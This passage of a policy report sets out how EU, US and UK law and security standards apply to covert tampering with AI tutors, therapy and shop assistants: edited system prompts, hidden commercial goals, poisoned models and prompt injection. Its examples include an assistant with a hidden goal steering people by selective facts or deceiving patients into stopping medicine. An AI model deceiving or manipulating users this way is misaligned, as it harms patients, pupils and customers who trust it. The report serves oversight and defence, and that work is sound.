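| Duties for high-risk uses in listed fields, including education | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of October 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Once they do, they will cover an older system only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the duty to tell people they are talking to AI was not postponed. That duty helps little against covert alteration, because a patient who knows she is talking to software still doesn't know that somebody has changed its instructions.

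The ban on manipulation carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
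3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

An assistant that deceived patients into stopping a necessary medicine could meet all four conditions. One that favoured a shop's own kettles would probably not meet the fourth, but the shop might still break EU consumer law. The Commission notes that under that law an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average customer's decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the choice, which matters because an assistant with a hidden goal can steer people by mentioning only some of the facts.

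The Act's ban applies to providers and deployers. An intruder is probably neither, since the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, so prosecutors would have to rely on computer-crime law. The vendor could still be at fault, because the ban does not require intent and the Commission expects providers to build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse. It is unclear how far that expectation covers tampering by an intruder. The guidelines are lenient when a model makes things up by accident, but less so in health and education.

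The Act's cybersecurity rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But the rule refers to third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That wording fits the break-in at McKinsey's Lilli better than the edit to Grok, which xAI blamed on someone who bypassed its review process.

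Many tutors and wellbeing assistants will not count as high-risk. In education, the Act's high-risk list covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a person should receive or watch for cheating in tests. A tutor that only gives hints is probably not covered, but one that scores pupils' answers and uses the scores to choose their next topic may be, because the list includes evaluations used to steer learning. The maths tutor described earlier stores quiz scores, so the school should ask its vendor how the tutor uses them.

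An assistant sold as a treatment for depression would normally be a medical device, and most such devices that use AI will fall under the high-risk rules from August 2028. A wellness app sold only for relaxation and conversation will usually fall outside those rules, even if people with depression use it in the same way. A shop's customer service assistant is not listed as high-risk either.

Operators of high-risk systems will have duties that apply regardless of who caused the problem. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data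 protection, provides otherwise. Keeping the clinic's version log for 12 months, as suggested, would meet this minimum, but keeping transcripts for 90 days might not if a regulator counted them as automatic logs.

An operator can unintentionally become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, as schools and clinics often do with assistants, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. A school can also become a provider by starting to use a general chatbot to grade essays. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A school should therefore read the terms before using a chatbot for a new purpose.

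The Omnibus also strengthened the rule requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model, tools or services. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs, and authorities can fine the parties for breaking the rule. The agreement protects the provider more than the school, which still has to negotiate its own contract.

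### Reporting, personal data and compensation in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, already applies in part. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
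- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within a month for an incident, or within 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability

Manufacturers report once, through a shared platform that sends each report to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop the product. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market. The full technical requirements take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

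Tampering by an outsider can count as a severe incident, and TechTarget gives the example of introducing malicious code into a product. An altered system prompt is ordinary text rather than code, but the Act's definition also covers damage to a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. If the Act covered the product in the counselling example and the clinic had told its vendor at 10:00 on day 9, the early warning would have been due by 10:00 on day 10 and the full notification by 10:00 on day 12.

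The Act covers online services mainly when an app or device needs them to work, so an assistant that people reach only through a website may fall outside it. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own incident rules. The Act's reporting duty falls on the manufacturer, not on a clinic or shop that buys the product. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this, which is another reason to put one in the contract.

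Data protection law may require the clinic itself to report an alteration. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration as well as theft, so a false note in a patient's memory record could count. A changed system prompt would not count by itself, because it contains no personal data, but the clinic would have to check whether the intruder had also read conversations. The clinic has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

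The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as an intruder, contributed to the harm. A customer who loses only money to a fraudulent payment link has no claim under the Directive.

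### United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest powers over commercial assistants. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which would include a company's false promise that nobody pays to influence its assistant. It also bans unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

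The ban on unfair practices can cover weak security against outsiders. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham over poor security after hackers had stolen customers' card details. The FTC could make a similar argument about a vendor that left its customers' system prompts open to editing, although it would have to show substantial injury. Small shops have no general exemption. The FTC has no power over public schools and most genuine charities, but it can act against their commercial vendors.

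The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a condition. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the FDA had authorised none. Manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet must submit a list of software components and a plan for dealing with security vulnerabilities. These requirements cover tampering by outsiders, but they apply only to medical devices. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is generally not a medical device, so the way a company markets a wellbeing assistant can determine whether the requirements apply.

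Several states passed laws on therapy or companion chatbots in 2025. Legislatures may have amended them since, so operators should check the current text.

| Law | Main requirement | Tampering by an outsider | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Nobody may offer therapy through AI alone; licensed professionals may use AI for supporting tasks | Not addressed, though the Act keeps AI out of therapeutic conversations | Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy |
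| Nevada, AB 406 | Suppliers may not present AI as able to provide professional mental health care; public schools may not use it to do a counsellor's mental health work | Not addressed | Wellness apps that make no such claim |
| Utah, HB 452 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and label advertisements | Not addressed; the duties concern the supplier's own conduct | Tutors and shop assistants |
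| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Possibly, if an alteration disables the procedure | Customer service chatbots |
| New York, AI companion law | Operators must have a similar procedure and remind users that they are talking to AI | Possibly, for the same reason | Customer service chatbots |

Utah's rule on advertisements comes closest to banning a hidden commercial goal, but it applies to the supplier, not to an intruder who adds one. In California, people injured by a violation can sue the operator. If someone removed the crisis procedure without the operator's knowledge, a court would have to decide whether the operator had still broken the law. Dated prompts and daily test messages would be useful evidence for the operator.

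### United Kingdom

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for AI in England's schools and colleges. Products should have "robust measures to prevent unauthorised modifications" that could reprogram them, and should let administrators give users different permissions. Suppliers should test each new version before release. Those who deal directly with schools are also responsible for assuring that the requirements are met further up the supply chain, so a plugin company can't answer a school's question about the model by saying that another company runs it.

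Three of the four alterations in the earlier risk assessment for a school tutor would also breach the standards. Under the standards, products should not use biased wording to steer pupils towards paid options, should not give finished answers by default, and should alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of distress. The fourth alteration, a wrong method in one topic, conflicts with the general expectation that a product consistently performs as intended. The standards also discourage names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", so a school that wants a friendly persona for its tutor should check what they allow.

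The standards are guidance, not law, although they use "must" for their main requirements, including security against malicious use. The education minister Bailey (2026), in *Schools*, also told Parliament that they set out safeguards that developers "must meet". A school can make the standards binding on a vendor by writing them into the contract. What they mean in practice is still developing, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for worked examples for a resource it is preparing with the department.

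The standards refer to binding laws, including the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access and modification a crime. The Act covers an intruder who edits an AI tutor's prompt. An employee with permission to edit is harder to prosecute, so a school should state in its written policy which changes staff may make and who must approve them.

In mental health, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software with a medical purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) judges that purpose by what the manufacturer claims and what the software does. An assistant that delivers treatment for anxiety would probably qualify as a medical device, but an app that offers general wellbeing tips probably would not. Manufacturers must monitor devices in use in Great Britain and report serious incidents. Those duties could apply if a patient was seriously harmed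 after tampering, but a clinic that uses a wellness app can't rely on them.

### What security standards require

When a clinic asks about security, a vendor may offer a certificate or mention a well-known standard, often one of four. NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with a companion profile for generative AI. ETSI, a European standards body, has a baseline for AI cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

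| Standard | Prompts | Models | Data | Form of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Prompt injection is among the risks to manage | Suggests checks on suppliers and components | Suggests records of data origin | No official certificate |
| ETSI baseline | A log of changes to system prompts | Published fingerprints; new security tests after major updates | Records of where training data came from | A vendor can state or have assessed how it meets each provision |
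| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific technical control | Processes for development, operation and suppliers | Processes for data quality and origin | Outside auditors can certify the organisation |
| OWASP list | Prompt injection and leaked system prompts | Supply-chain flaws and poisoned models | Poisoned data and weaknesses in retrieval | None; it is a list of risks and remedies |

ETSI's baseline most closely matches the controls in this report. It encourages developers to help operators prepare for model changes, for example through preview access and fixed versions. A clinic could copy the baseline's provisions on prompts and updates into a contract.

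An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that auditors found a working management system, not that any particular assistant resists tampering. It may cover only one department or product line, so an operator should ask to see its scope. OWASP's list is more useful to a developer checking an application for known weaknesses. But it doesn't treat an unauthorised edit by an employee as a separate risk, so a vendor could address all ten entries and still let its support staff rewrite every customer's prompt without a second person's approval.

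Ordinary mental health apps often have weaker security than any of these standards assume. On 22 and 23 January 2026 the security firm Oversecured scanned ten Android apps with more than 14.7 million installs between them. Ticong (2026), in *Millions at Risk as Android Mental Health Apps Expose Sensitive Data*, reports that the scanner flagged 1,575 flaws, dozens of them high severity. Some apps stored sensitive information where other apps on the phone could read it. Others created login tokens or encryption values with an insecure random number generator. Only four apps had received an update in February, and at least one had received none since September 2024.

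Oversecured sells this kind of scan and used an automated tool. It withheld the apps' names and the technical details, so outsiders can't check how many of the flaws an attacker could use. One mood and habit tracker accounts for about 10 million of the installs, and only three of the ten apps are listed as AI products, accounting for about 2.5 million. Oversecured was looking for exposed data and did not show that anyone had altered a chatbot's replies. The scan is still relevant because an intruder who can guess a login token might be able to add messages to someone else's conversation. According to Oversecured, the list included products with special FDA designations and published clinical trials, so neither is evidence to a clinic that an app is secure.

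### Whether the rules should be stricter

One argument for stricter rules is that patients and pupils cannot inspect an assistant's instructions, and most participants in the experiments on hidden goals reported nothing suspicious. Another is that vendors who pay for signed prompts and independent tests may lose business to cheaper rivals whose products look the same. Existing rules also exclude many wellness apps because of how their makers describe them, even though an altered reply from such an app could harm a distressed person as much as one from a clinic's assistant.

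Complying with strict rules costs small services more per user. An outside assessment costing £20,000 (an assumed figure) would come to £1 per patient for a service with 20,000 patients and £100 per patient for one with 200. Some small charities would shut down their assistants. The EU gave similar reasons for its own delay, saying that late technical standards and assessment bodies that were not fully set up had made compliance more burdensome than it expected.

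Losing access to AI therapy can also cause harm. Oversecured cites a figure that 56% of US adults with a mental illness receive no treatment. Many of them would not see a therapist if their state banned AI therapy. Some might turn to a general chatbot that has no named clinician, no crisis procedure and no record of changes. Supporters of a ban could reply that AI therapy is not yet safe enough to fill the gap, and the failures in simulated counselling are good evidence for this. But that argument is about whether the assistant works as designed, and a state could accept or reject it without addressing tampering.

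Rules aimed at tampering need not reduce access much. For every wellbeing assistant, whatever its maker calls it, a legislature could require a dated record of its instructions, approval of changes by two people, and prompt notice to affected users. Most of this takes staff time rather than a clinical trial. The legislature could require signed prompts and independent tests only for assistants that treat patients or have many young users. A regulator that orders an unsafe assistant offline should also make sure someone is available to answer people in crisis, because some will keep writing to it after it closes.
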